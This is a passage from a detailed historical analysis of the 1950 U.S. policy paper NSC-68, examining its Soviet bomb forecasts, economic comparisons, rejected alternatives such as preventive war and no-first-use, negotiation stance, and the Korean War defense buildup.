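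NSC-68 supports him on the main point. It describes what Soviet forces could do and what Soviet leaders might be tempted to do, and it treats 1954 as a date that prompt action could postpone. But his summary is milder than the original. The conclusions of NSC-68 refer to "a surprise atomic attack" and to whether the country could survive the first blow. Chapter V adds that nothing in Soviet theory or practice justified predicting that the Kremlin would hold back if it thought one blow could bring the United States down. A reader in 1950 could understandably have expected an attack once the Soviets had the means.

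Two months earlier, in a February study of Soviet moves, Nitze thought that Soviet leaders had become more willing to take risks, including using force in local areas, and that the chance of war by miscalculation had risen. The study did not suggest that Moscow was plotting a surprise attack (discussed in Wilson, *America's Cold Warrior*, Cornell University Press). War through risk-taking or miscalculation is a more plausible danger than a planned first strike, but it doesn't depend on the Soviets reaching 200 bombs, so it gives no basis for a danger date.

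By 1953 official opinion had become calmer. A national policy paper from that year, excerpted by Alpha History, judged that the Soviet Union did not seem likely to launch a general war deliberately through mid-1955, a period that includes all of 1954. This doesn't refute NSC-68, whose warning applied to a United States that had done nothing, and the 1953 paper gave American power to retaliate as one reason for its judgment. It also cited the change of leadership in Moscow and unrest in the satellite states. NSC-68 had listed the succession to Stalin and relations with the satellites among Soviet weaknesses, but had dismissed such weaknesses as of secondary significance for the time being.

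### A rich country with a small army

The economic chapters of NSC-68 give a very different estimate of the balance, putting Soviet output in 1949 at $65 billion and American output at $250 billion. With the European members of the Atlantic alliance and the Soviet satellites included, the totals were $334 billion for the American side and $86 billion for the Soviet side. The Soviet Union made about a quarter as much steel as the United States and about an eighth as much crude oil.

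The drafters were alarmed by how each country used its output. NSC-68 gives the shares that went to defense and to investment, but not the dollar amounts. The amounts in this table are those shares multiplied by each country's total output.

| 1949 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output | $65 billion | $250 billion |
| Share spent on defense | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| Implied defense spending | $9.0 billion | $16.3 billion |
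| Share spent on investment | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| Implied investment | $16.5 billion | $34.0 billion |

The Soviet Union devoted twice as large a share of its output to defense as the United States did, but the United States spent nearly twice as much money. Even Louis Johnson's ceiling of $13 billion would have left American spending well ahead. This gives some support to Thompson's doubts that much more money was needed.

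NSC-68 argued that a dollar bought more fighting power in the Soviet Union, because Soviet soldiers and civilians lived on very little and the army used simpler equipment. This was a fair point about pay and food, though nobody in 1950 could say how much difference it made. NSC-68 also tried to avoid the problem of prices by comparing materials, reporting that the Soviet military used nearly twice as much steel as the American military and between 8 and 26 percent more aluminum.

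NSC-68 also gave percentages for crude oil but did not compare the quantities. By its figures, the Soviet military used 18.5 percent of 33 million tons, or about 6 million, while the American military used 5.6 percent of 276.5 million, or more than 15 million. Oil was important to the United States, which relied on bombers and ships. The omission may have been innocent, but NSC-68 compared quantities only for the two materials in which the Soviet Union led.

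The stronger part of NSC-68's case concerned time. Soviet industry was already close to its limit, while the American economy had a great deal in reserve. NSC-68 estimated that in an emergency the Soviet Union could raise the share of its resources going to military purposes and investment from about 40 percent to about 50, or roughly $6.5 billion more on an output of $65 billion. In 1949 the United States spent about 8 percent of its output on the military and foreign aid, or roughly $20 billion of the $255 billion total used in chapter IX, which is slightly higher than the figure used elsewhere. Chapter VI holds that this share could exceed 50 percent, or about $128 billion.

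The increase alone, $107 billion, is far larger than the whole Soviet economy. NSC-68 is not entirely consistent about the 50 percent figure, which in chapter IX also covers investment, which then took 14 percent. If investment kept that share, 36 percent, or about $92 billion, would remain for the military and aid, still an increase of more than $70 billion.

The figure was a ceiling, and NSC-68 did not propose spending anything close to it in peacetime. The Second World War showed that the ceiling was realistic. Between 1939 and 1944 the government had taken an extra $60 billion to $65 billion a year out of the economy, in 1939 prices, while personal consumption rose by about a fifth. The United States had nearly five million unemployed in March 1950, so some of the resources for a buildup were idle.

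This economic advantage could reassure an American reader about a long war. But NSC-68 estimated that a real increase in military power would take two to three years in peacetime, and somewhat less in a declared emergency. It described the larger economy as "inoperative" in the struggle for power until then. American strength was mostly potential, and the bomb forecast implied that from 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to destroy much of that potential before the United States could use it.

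### Thorp's objection

NSC-68 also claimed that, although a large American economic advantage would probably remain, the Soviet Union would under present policies be "steadily reducing the discrepancy" by investing a larger share of its output. Willard Thorp, the assistant secretary of state for economic affairs, objected in April 1950 that the gap was not closing. He was well placed to judge, since he had worked on business cycles and finance before entering government and had been a professor at Amherst College since 1927, as he told McKinzie and Wilson (1971) in *Oral History Interview with Willard L. Thorp*.

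By NSC-68's figures, the Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output than the United States did, but the United States invested about twice as many dollars. Suppose that in both countries four dollars of investment add one dollar to yearly output. Soviet output would then grow by about 6.4 percent in a year, or $4.1 billion, and American output by 3.4 percent, or $8.5 billion. After that year the United States would produce 3.74 times as much as the Soviet Union, down from 3.85 times, but its lead in dollars would have grown from $185 billion to about $189 billion.

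If those growth rates continued, the American lead in dollars would keep widening for about 26 years, and the Soviet Union would need about 48 years to catch up. Different assumptions about the return on investment change the dates, but as long as they are the same for both countries, the lead still widens for years before it shrinks. So the drafters were right if they meant the ratio between the two economies, and Thorp was right if he meant the gap in dollars. The dollar gap seems more relevant to an arms competition, because a country buys weapons with its output, not its growth rate.

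Thorp's position has a weakness too. The United States was in a recession in 1949, and national output fell from $262 billion in 1948 to an annual rate of $256 billion in the second half of 1949. If Soviet output rose that year, the gap narrowed on either measure. But NSC-68 gives no Soviet total for 1948, and figures for one year cannot establish a trend. It also says that with high employment the American economy could soon reach $300 billion, and the extra $50 billion would equal about three-quarters of total Soviet output.

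The idea that the Soviet economy was catching up survived for more than a decade. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that it would overtake the American economy. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* says the agency did much to ease that fear by reporting that Soviet growth was slowing, to only 2.5 percent in 1963. NSC-68 could have left the claim out without much loss, since the danger of 1954 came from forces and bombs that a much smaller economy could produce. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters were reluctant to count any long-run trend in America's favor.

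### The forecast and the later count

Historians now have estimates of both stockpiles. The Soviet figures below come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a disarmament group's copy of a published series. The American totals appear there and in Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cautions that such figures are estimates because governments keep their weapons programs secret.

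| Year | Forecast of Soviet bombs (mid-year) | Later estimate of Soviet bombs | American stockpile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 369 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 | 1,436 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 2,063 |

The CIA's forecast was fairly accurate for an estimate of a secret program in a closed country, made only months after its first test. It was too high for 1950, but the later figures for the next three years fall within its ranges, twice near the bottom and once near the top. For 1954 it predicted 200 bombs, a third more than the later figure of 150, and the Soviet Union reached 200 in 1955. Small differences mean little, because the later series gives one number a year and the forecast was for the middle of each year. Under NSC-68's assumption about delivery, 60 to 90 of 150 bombs would have reached their targets.

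The last column matters more because NSC-68 gives five years of Soviet figures but no number for the American stockpile, only a statement that it could deliver a serious blow. There were good reasons to keep that number secret, even in a secret paper. But readers who saw the figure of 200 Soviet bombs could not compare it with the 2,063 bombs the United States would have that year, about ten times as many. They also could not judge how hard a successful first strike would be. Gartner counts 1,500 weapons that American bombers could deliver in 1954. To win by surprise, the Soviet Union would have had to use 80 to 120 bombs to cripple American industry and prevent the delivery of nearly all those weapons.

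NSC-68's argument could still hold, because an attack that destroyed American bombers on the runway could in principle make even a ten-to-one lead in bombs useless in a morning. But the number of Soviet bombs was the wrong basis for a danger date. The number of American bombers that would survive an attack, and how soon they could take off, would have been more informative, and NSC-68 gave no estimate of either.

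NSC-68 also understated the difficulty of getting Soviet bombs to the United States. It said that the Soviet Union already had more than enough aircraft to deliver its bombs, which was true as a count of aircraft. But the main Soviet bomber was the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, which could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight. The Tu-95, which could fly to the United States and back, entered service in 1956. A government willing to sacrifice its crews could still have attacked with the Tu-4, so the threat was real. But an attack by slow, propeller-driven aircraft flying one-way over the Arctic, all of which had to arrive without warning, was much riskier than the figure of 40 to 60 percent suggests.

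The largest error concerned the army. NSC-68 contains no count of Soviet divisions, but Nitze said in 1993 that the drafters had relied on intelligence assessments, some of which had turned out to be "significantly inflated". His example was a CIA estimate of some 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that only a third were at full strength, another third were at half strength, and the rest had only a skeleton of officers and men. Counting the half-strength divisions as halves and leaving out the skeleton ones gives the equivalent of about 88 full divisions, half the number in the estimate.

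A government can fill a skeleton division with reservists, so 175 divisions may be a reasonable measure of what the Soviet Union could have fielded after mobilizing. But mobilization takes time, and other governments would probably notice it. According to Wilson's biography of Nitze, the Joint Chiefs informally believed in early February 1950 that the Soviet Union could begin a major attack without the usual signs of preparation. Only the full-strength divisions could have attacked without mobilizing first.

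It is harder to say whether 58 divisions would have been enough to overrun Western Europe. NSC-68 reported the Joint Chiefs' view that Soviet and satellite forces could do so immediately, except perhaps in Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Western armies on the continent were weak in 1950, and a smaller Soviet force might still have beaten them. The discovery about the divisions therefore weakens the claim of an overwhelming surprise attack more than the claim that Western Europe needed better defenses. It does much more to weaken the prediction that, under existing programs, Western Europe would probably be unable to resist effectively even by 1960.

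American officials also underestimated Soviet technology. They had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and they knew very little about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb. NSC-68 cites only "some evidence" that the Soviet Union was acquiring materials for thermonuclear research, and gives no date by which it might have such a weapon. Nitze said in 1993 that Soviet development had begun three months before Truman's January 1950 decision to develop a hydrogen bomb.

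By 1953 both countries had thermonuclear bombs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), although the first Soviet device was comparatively weak. It was tested in August 1953, before the danger date, and had a yield of about 400 kilotons, perhaps 25 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. NSC-68 had measured the danger in fission bombs, and an attacker with hydrogen bombs would need to deliver far fewer than 100.

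## The four courses of action and the meaning of superior strength

The danger date of 1954 assumed that American programs would not change. In chapter IX, which Drew reprints, Nitze's group compared continuing those programs with three other courses: isolation, war, and a faster buildup of the free world's political, economic and military strength. The group chose the buildup. Its reasons for rejecting the other three are uneven, and it left out courses that senior officials had discussed only months earlier.

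### Continuing as now, and isolation

NSC-68 argued against continuing existing policy because the United States and its allies had too few forces ready to fight. If war came in the next few years, they could deliver an atomic blow but would then have to fight delaying actions while they mobilized. Short of war, every limited Soviet move would leave them to choose between total war and "ineffectual protests and half measures". NSC-68 predicted that allies would notice this and drift toward neutrality, causing the United States to withdraw gradually until it had lost vital positions. It also argued that current aid programs were unlikely to end Europe's shortage of dollars or keep moderate governments in power in countries such as India and Indonesia.

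The point about limited moves is the best part of this argument, because it follows from a shortage of troops and would hold even if Soviet leaders had no design for world domination. The claim about the trend is weaker. The drafters asserted a "sharp and growing disparity" between American needs and capabilities but, as Thompson had complained, never described the programs they called inadequate.

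Isolation had supporters. Drew notes in his introduction that Senator Robert Taft's wing of the Republican party opposed any extended engagement abroad. Former President Herbert Hoover called in December 1950 for making the Western Hemisphere a "Gibraltar". Withdrawal seemed to match commitments to means. NSC-68 argued that strength is relative. If the United States withdrew, the Soviet Union would probably dominate most of Eurasia without a fight and acquire "a potential far superior to our own". Americans would then have to give in or fight alone.

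NSC-68's own figures do not support "far superior", at least in the short run. Adding the output figures in Chapter VI (in Drew) for the Soviet bloc and the European members of the Atlantic alliance gives $170 billion, against $250 billion for the United States, and 63 million tons of steel against 80 million. The enlarged bloc would have led in coal and had three times the American population, but Europe would probably have produced less under conquest.

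Isolation would still have been a poor choice. If Soviet leaders had spent the same share of the larger total on defense as they did in 1949, they would have had about $23 billion a year for arms, compared with the $16 billion the United States was spending. An isolated America could have matched that only by arming much more heavily, which would have removed isolation's main attraction. NSC-68 made a similar point when it predicted that Americans would end up with a regimented economy.

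NSC-68 also argued that the first course would lead to the second, because a country that failed to match its forces to its commitments would eventually lose those commitments. In effect, it rejected the first course as a slow withdrawal and the second as a quick one.

### Preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union soon. Acheson mentioned one school that advocated dropping a bomb on the Russians, according to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949). Advocates of an attack argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way except using its army. Some added that democracies could not mobilize without the crisis of war. NSC-68 called this second argument powerful "in the light of history" and said the free world had to prove it wrong.

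The premises of NSC-68 gave reason to take preventive war seriously. If Soviet leaders could never tolerate free societies and would have a dangerous arsenal by 1954, and the United States had a large atomic lead in 1950, it is fair to ask why Americans should have waited to attack.

NSC-68 argued that an attack would not work because atomic weapons alone probably could not defeat the Soviet Union or hold back its army. A long war would follow, and Western Europe, the main thing worth defending, would suffer most. NSC-68 also objected on moral grounds. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just. The victors would struggle to build a decent international order afterward and would be hardly closer to winning the conflict of ideas.

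The practical answer was temporary. It described what American forces could do in 1950, and the buildup the drafters wanted would have made it easier to defend Europe during such a war. As time passed, the case against attacking therefore had to depend more on the moral answer, which is oddly indirect and mostly about how people would feel and what they would think of the United States. The drafters did not say plainly in this passage that it would be wrong to kill great numbers of people whose government had not attacked. But they treated the objection as decisive, writing that these considerations "rule out an attack".

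NSC-68 allowed one exception, for a strike that was demonstrably a counterattack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". It added in parentheses that striking first was becoming more valuable, so the United States had to be ready to strike as soon as the enemy attacked and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

Strategists call this pre-emption. A preventive war starts because a rival is growing stronger, and a pre-emptive one because the rival is about to attack. NSC-68 defined "preventive" war as any military attack not provoked by an attack on the United States or its allies. That definition covers both kinds of war, so the parenthesis permits pre-emption, which the definition had ruled out.

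Pre-emption is defensible in principle, especially for a country whose bombers might not survive a first strike. In practice, it is hard to know when an attack is coming. NSC-68 required proof, but it also held that a police state could hide its preparations, so an American president would probably have had to act on ambiguous signs. Soviet bombers going on alert because Moscow feared an American strike would have looked much like bombers preparing to launch one. If both governments followed the same rule, either one's precautions could have provoked the other to attack. NSC-68 does not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and it says the country still had to build the warning systems needed for that judgment.

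### The courses left off the list

The arguments against isolation and preventive war are mostly good, but a president could not use them to decide how much to spend on defense. The fourth course was "more rapid" than existing programs, which could mean anything from a few extra divisions to a threefold increase in the military budget. Nitze gave the threefold increase as his own estimate at the time, in a 1993 speech that Drew prints. A reader who ruled out the two extremes and agreed that current programs fell somewhat short could have supported a modest increase. Nitze's group did not assess that option, beyond warning that half-measures would be "more costly and more dangerous".

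NSC-68 also omits Kennan's alternative. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997), Kennan regretted not specifying that only Western Europe and Japan had to be sheltered at all costs. Melvyn Leffler, a historian writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), adds that Kennan's priority was to rebuild them. This strategy differed from both isolation and continuing everything the government was doing. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) attributes Kennan's defeat to his reliance on Soviet intentions, when colleagues were unwilling to risk his being wrong. That is a respectable reason for rejecting his strategy, but NSC-68 does not present the strategy to the president as one of the choices.

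Acheson himself had suggested another course at a Policy Planning Staff meeting in November 1949. According to the minutes, he proposed a pause of 18 to 24 months on the hydrogen bomb, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". During the pause, officials would draft treaties with the Soviet Union on atomic weapons, conventional arms, Germany, Japan and subversion. They would set each treaty aside before it was final and review them all together at the end. Each country might post four observers in the other, or none if that proved too difficult. Meanwhile the government would put the economy in order and prepare the public. If no agreement was in sight by the end of the pause, it would go ahead with both atomic and hydrogen bombs.

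Truman's decision of 31 January ruled out the pause, which the drafters had to accept, but left the treaties possible. Acheson's plan had called for talks with a deadline before a buildup, but by April he was backing a paper that put the buildup first.

A fourth omission is a ban on thermonuclear tests. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in The New York Review of Books in May 1982 that the United States could have offered the Soviet Union such a ban. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this in October 1949, in the same minority report that called the weapon almost genocidal. They wanted to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, so a test ban would have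 gone a long way toward banning the weapon.

Bundy found no record that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate or that government staff studied their idea. He admitted that his version relied partly on hindsight and that Stalin might well have refused. But the United States could still have made the offer while Nitze's group was at work, because the first true thermonuclear test did not take place until November 1952. Bundy complained that officials had given Truman "a crude choice between racing ahead and falling behind". NSC-68 added only isolation and war to those choices.

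NSC-68 compares the buildup with its weakest alternatives. I would not call the list rigged, because the drafters believed in their recommendation and a policy paper has to leave things out.

### Why containment needed superior strength

Chapter VI of NSC-68 (in Drew) calls superior overall power "cardinal" to containment and gives two reasons. The first is that containment was a policy of "calculated and gradual coercion", which was "no more than a policy of bluff" without superior military strength, either ready or quickly mobilizable. American officials were promising to resist Soviet moves in Europe and Asia, but they could not credibly threaten atomic war over a small loss.

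That argument supports having enough troops to meet a limited attack, but it does not show that the free world needed to be stronger overall, since a defender can often hold with fewer forces than the attacker. In NSC-68, containment was meant to block Soviet expansion, and also to induce a "retraction" of Soviet control and foster "the seeds of destruction" within the Soviet system. These further aims required superiority, because pushing a rival back takes more strength than stopping it. Kennan had also hoped for a Soviet retreat, but he expected it to come mainly from frustration and time.

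The second reason was that dictatorships can act secretly and fast, while a democracy debates openly and slowly, so its rivals can see its weaknesses and exploit them before it responds. NSC-68 concluded that it was too dangerous for the United States "to operate on a narrow margin of strength" and that only "clearly superior overall power" would make up for this vulnerability.

A slow decision-maker does need some reserve against surprise, but the argument sets no size for that reserve and could justify almost any amount. It also leaves out democracy's strengths. A few pages earlier, the same chapter describes American society as "fundamentally more cohesive than the Soviet system", which relied on force and fear. If open debate produces commitments that people will stand by, a democracy already has part of the reserve it needs.

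The first priority in building superior strength was to reduce Western inferiority in conventional forces, which would take more ground, air and sea power, rather than to enlarge the stock of atomic bombs. This was because, according to Nitze's 1993 speech, the study had concluded that the net benefit of American nuclear forces would decline toward zero in the long run as Soviet forces grew. Allies had to contribute too, and NSC-68 held that their will to do so would depend on what the United States did first. The program in chapter IX also included higher taxes, cuts in domestic programs, economic aid, civil defense, better intelligence and psychological warfare.

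Under NSC-68, the free world needed military superiority for certain basic tasks, but did not have to match the Soviet Union "item for item". These tasks included defending the Western Hemisphere and essential allied areas, protecting the factories and bases needed for mobilization, striking at Soviet war industry, and keeping supply lines open. The places to defend included Western Europe, the Western Pacific, Africa, the Middle East, and the sea lanes to them, so forces superior for these tasks would have come close to superiority everywhere outside the Soviet bloc.

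Soviet leaders might have seen such forces as preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then arms in response. Several of Nitze's consultants raised versions of this problem, according to Wilson's biography of him, but Nitze did not accept that the United States shared the blame for the Cold War. He thought Soviet probing had begun when American forces went home in 1945.

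NSC-68 advised the government to stress the program's "essentially defensive character" when announcing it. But the program also included covert operations to foment "unrest and revolt in selected strategic satellite countries", which would have given Soviet leaders some grounds for doubting the announcement.

### More bombs, and the refusal to renounce first use

Nitze's group wanted the United States to rely less on atomic weapons but still build more of them. In chapter VIII, which Drew reprints, they wrote that the United States would benefit in the long term if all countries eliminated these weapons from their peacetime forces. Until that was possible, they wanted to increase the American stockpile as fast as other considerations allowed, and to produce and stockpile hydrogen bombs if these proved feasible and "would add significantly to our net capability". They thought the risk of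 Soviet pressure or attack would rise greatly if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. If the United States got it first, it could for a while "bring increased pressure on the USSR". They thus expected either country to use a lead for coercion, which helps explain why neither would willingly let the other get ahead.

NSC-68 then considered a promise not to use atomic weapons unless an enemy had used them first, now called a no-first-use policy, and gave three reasons against it. First, allies would take the promise as a sign that the United States meant to abandon them, and the Soviet Union would take it as an admission of weakness. Second, Soviet leaders would judge American capabilities and pay little attention to declarations. Third, the United States could not make the promise honestly while it might need atomic weapons to achieve its aims in a war.

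The first and second reasons conflict, because Moscow would not learn much about American weakness from a declaration it ignored. The point about allies is stronger, because Western Europe had no other protection against the Soviet army. The third reason suggests that the refusal might be temporary, since the United States could make the promise honestly once conventional forces could hold without atomic weapons. Oppenheimer had asked the group about something close to this in February. Nitze himself had favored starting the study with a presumption that the United States would use atomic weapons only in retaliation. Bundy writes that the idea faded later that winter as the military insisted on usable nuclear superiority, and that nobody ever proposed it to Truman.

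Kennan wanted to begin with a promise not to use the bomb first. His memorandum on the international control of atomic energy, dated 20 January 1950, challenged the assumption that the United States should be free to do so. It came too late to affect the hydrogen bomb decision, because Truman had made up his mind by the 19th. In *The Illusion of Nuclear Security*, Kennan (1981) described the American unwillingness to rule out first use as the heart of the misconceptions driving the arms race. He wrote this three decades later, during another debate about nuclear weapons, but his remarks at the time suggest a similar view. In November 1949 he had warned colleagues that all of American policy was in danger of becoming "tied to the atom bomb".

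Kennan's draft proposed a temporary international control agreement, based on a scheme that two scientists had published in 1947, under which countries would suspend large-scale atomic production. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, thought that some of its inspection provisions were inadequate for American security and that the Soviet Union would like them no better than the stricter ones it had already rejected. He also saw no sense in giving up the chief American offensive weapon without large cuts in the Soviet army. More fundamentally, he objected to treating the bomb as morally different from other weapons, and thought the only way to prevent its use was to prevent war.

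Hickerson's criticism of the inspection plan is hard to answer, because a compromise that neither government would accept is worth little. His point about the Soviet army bears on the main disagreement between Kennan and Nitze. Both disliked American dependence on the bomb, but Nitze wanted to build up conventional forces before considering whether to give up first use, because he thought the Soviet army might otherwise advance. Kennan did not expect it to advance, so he could accept a period of conventional weakness. Only someone who shared Kennan's estimate of the risk could promise at once not to use the bomb first, and after August 1949 most of official Washington doubted that estimate.

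### Talks as a tactic

NSC-68 does not treat negotiation as a fifth course. It argues that an agreement roughly reflects the strength of the parties, so talks in 1950 would have produced bad terms for the United States. It also argues that Soviet negotiators had built-in advantages, because Moscow could conceal its own situation, ignore public opinion at home, make offers without consulting allies, and appeal to the public in other countries while keeping foreign governments from reaching the Soviet public.

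Negotiation was still useful, because people in free countries would not support a costly buildup unless their governments seemed willing to talk. Failed talks with the Soviet Union would also make it easier to sign separate agreements with Japan, West Germany and Austria. Later, if the buildup worked, treaties could "record" a gradual Soviet withdrawal. Acheson had set out terms for living with the Soviet Union in a speech at Berkeley on 16 March 1950, which Drew summarizes. They included peace treaties with Germany, Austria and Japan, Soviet withdrawal from the satellites, control of all armaments, and more access to the Soviet Union for foreign people and ideas. NSC-68 says that an offer to negotiate along these lines "could be only a tactic" for some time after the decision to rearm.

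The drafters were candid in using this word, but it does not prove that the offer was a sham. They wanted terms that the public would find fair, and insisted that the terms require the Soviet Union only to act consistently with the United Nations Charter. But they believed that the Soviet system made this impossible, so they expected a refusal and planned to use it to build support for rearmament.

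The drafters were less sure what to do if the Soviet Union accepted. If it agreed to effective control of both atomic and conventional arms but changed nothing else, the United States would "have to consider very carefully whether we could accept". They thought this unlikely. Still, this reservation contradicts their statement that the terms should ask only for decent conduct and arms control, and a Soviet diplomat who had read it could reasonably have called the offer insincere.

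In chapter VI, NSC-68 takes a more patient view. It warns that a "diplomatic freeze", which it says already existed, tended to defeat the purposes of containment by raising tensions and making it harder for Moscow to moderate its behavior. It recommends leaving the Soviet Union a way to retreat without losing face. In November Kennan had asked what door the United States was leaving open for the Russians. Under the plan in chapter IX, the United States would open that door only after several years of rearmament.

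### Verification, and what Moscow could have offered

Some of the drafters' caution had a sound technical basis. No control system, they wrote, could keep countries from making atomic weapons in a long war. It could only remove the weapons from peacetime forces and give notice when someone cheated. How much time that notice bought depended on what countries had destroyed:

- Dismantling bombs would gain little, because casings and firing mechanisms are easy to make and a bomb does not take long to assemble.
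- Eliminating stocks of fissionable material and controlling new production would prevent a war from starting with a surprise atomic attack.
- Destroying every plant that could make the material in quantity would add an appreciable delay, at the price of giving up some peaceful uses of atomic energy.
- Control of raw materials might lengthen the delay further.

There might also be no notice of a violation, because inspectors could miss a hidden stock or a secret plant. The official plan, which the United Nations had endorsed over Soviet opposition, therefore required an international authority to own and run the world's atomic industry from the mine onward, with unlimited inspection everywhere. The Soviet government would not open its territory that far. The authority also had to be free of Soviet domination, but Moscow regarded any country it did not control as an American client, so it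 was hard to imagine an authority both sides would trust.

Part of this analysis, however, favored negotiating quickly. NSC-68 noted that as the Soviet stockpile grew, so would the amount that Moscow could hide, and "the earlier an agreement is consummated the greater the security". By the paper's forecasts, a hidden tenth of the Soviet material would have been enough for one or two bombs in mid-1950 and 20 in mid-1954. A hydrogen bomb would make each hidden pound far more destructive. Waiting for superior strength might have improved the American bargaining position, but it would also have made cheating harder to detect and more dangerous. NSC-68 recorded both effects but did not weigh them against each other.

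The final, political condition in NSC-68 was concrete evidence of a "decisive change in Soviet policies". Until such evidence appeared, the United States was to assume Soviet bad faith. Here too, the paper expressed doubt that the policies could change unless the system did.

It is hard to construct a Soviet offer that would have met NSC-68's condition. An offer to accept only atomic control would have failed, because the United States would have lost its main weapon while the Soviet army stayed in place. An offer that also limited conventional forces would have earned careful consideration. Adding the peace treaties and a withdrawal from Eastern Europe might have been enough, but by then Stalin would have conceded most of what the Cold War was about. NSC-68 did say that real inspection would "reflect or at least initiate" a change in the Soviet system, so full access for inspectors might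 itself have counted as the evidence it required, though Stalin was very unlikely to grant it. The condition could be met in principle, but it left no room for a small first step.

The test ban Fermi and Rabi had in mind would have avoided much of this difficulty. It needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and little trust, because air sampling had already detected the Soviet explosion of August 1949. It would not have removed any existing bombs, and the drafters could fairly have called it no substitute for real control. But in 1963 the two governments signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, without inspection, and Bundy pointed out in 1982 that it had lasted almost twenty years. By 1963 Stalin was dead and the United States was much stronger, which fits Nitze's advice to build first and talk later, but the Soviet Union was still a one-party dictatorship with closed borders.

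## Korea, the cost and the buildup of 1950 to 1953

NSC-68 called for a buildup before talks but gave no cost for it. Nitze recalled in a 1993 speech, printed by Drew, that Acheson had wanted to settle the policy first. Nitze himself estimated that the military budget would have to rise to about $40 billion a year for the next four or five years. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS and National Policy*, an official history, members of his group informally agreed on $35 billion or even $50 billion, when the plan at the time was for $13 billion.

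Nitze discussed the $40 billion with Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's panel of economists. Keyserling would have preferred to spend the money on domestic programs, but he thought the economy could support the spending if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. The budget ceiling was based on the opposite view, that more military spending would damage the economy. When the Council reviewed NSC-68 in May, it found that substantial new programs would not seriously threaten living standards, but it was less sure that Congress and the public would believe this.

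Truman was still cutting defense spending, and told reporters on 4 May that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. According to Ojserkis's doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Truman asked Johnson that month to look for another half a billion dollars in savings. Johnson had asked Congress in late April for $350 million more for aircraft and antisubmarine forces, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff history suggests that NSC-68 had some influence on this. But General Dwight Eisenhower had already told a Senate subcommittee that the budget might need as much as $500 million more, so NSC-68 cannot fully explain even that small increase.

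The first cost estimates for NSC-68 were also far below Nitze's figure. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the Navy, priced the forces he thought attainable at $15.3 billion for 1954. The State Department proposed an average of $2.5 billion a year in military aid to Western Europe, and civil defense planners wanted $3.6 billion by 1954. These add up to $21.4 billion, about half of what Nitze envisioned for the military budget alone. These early proposals might have grown, but they are the best available evidence of what the government would have done with NSC-68 without a war.

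### The invasion of South Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. American leaders assumed that the Soviet Union had ordered the attack or at least allowed it, and by 30 June Truman had committed ground, sea and air forces. The first American troops came from occupation duty in Japan, where infantry regiments had two battalions instead of three. Ojserkis reports that the 24th Infantry Division entered Korea with 16,000 soldiers on 1 July and had 8,660 left three weeks later. The defeats strongly supported NSC-68's argument that the United States had too few forces in being.

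Acheson told the Cabinet on 14 July that Europeans had gone from elation at the American intervention to "petrified fright", because they could now see how little the United States had to fight with. He wanted Truman to request more money within days. If Truman had to choose between too little and too much, Acheson said, "he should ask for too much". On 24 July Truman asked Congress for an extra $10.5 billion for defense, and another $1.2 billion in early August. The administration was at least as worried about Europe as about Asia, where the war was. Truman also requested $4 billion more in military aid, of which $3.5 billion was for Western Europe and only $303 million for the Far East.

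American intelligence officers brought the danger date forward too. In August the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the Joint Chiefs, concluded that the best time for the Soviet Union to start a war would begin in 1951 and culminate about 1953. The committee expected Soviet opportunities to shrink as the West rearmed, so Moscow would have a reason to act before the buildup was complete. NSC-68 had instead based its date on the number of Soviet bombs. British intelligence officers thought the Soviet economy and air defenses were too weak for the Kremlin to risk a general war before 1955, and the two groups never resolved the disagreement.

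### NSC-68/1 and its two admissions

An interagency committee had been working since May on the cost estimates that Truman wanted. In its August draft, the committee estimated both obligations and expenditures for all national security programs. Obligations are the commitments a government makes, such as a contract for bombers, and expenditures are the payments that follow, often a year or more later. For fiscal 1951 (July 1950 to June 1951), the committee put obligations at $45.7 billion but expenditures at only $25.5 billion. Expenditures over five years came to $188.5 billion, an average of $37.7 billion a year. That average is close to Nitze's private estimate, although his covered only the military budget.

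The committee thought these numbers were probably too low and soon raised them. NSC-68/1, the version that went to the NSC on 21 September, put expenditures at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953, more than 40 percent above the August draft's figure for that year. The 1953 figure covered the armed forces, foreign aid, civil defense, stockpiles of raw materials, propaganda, intelligence and internal security, so it is not a defense budget.

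NSC-68/1, which Drew reprints in part, conceded of the buildup's first two or three years that "the risk of global war within that period may be increased". It argued that the United States had to take this risk because otherwise it would lose to the Soviet Union piece by piece. The admission is a serious one for a policy meant to avoid war. It follows fairly directly from the Joint Intelligence Committee's reasoning, since a rival who expects to be weaker later has some reason to fight now. NSC-68/1 did not estimate how much the risk would rise or compare it with the risk of a slower buildup.

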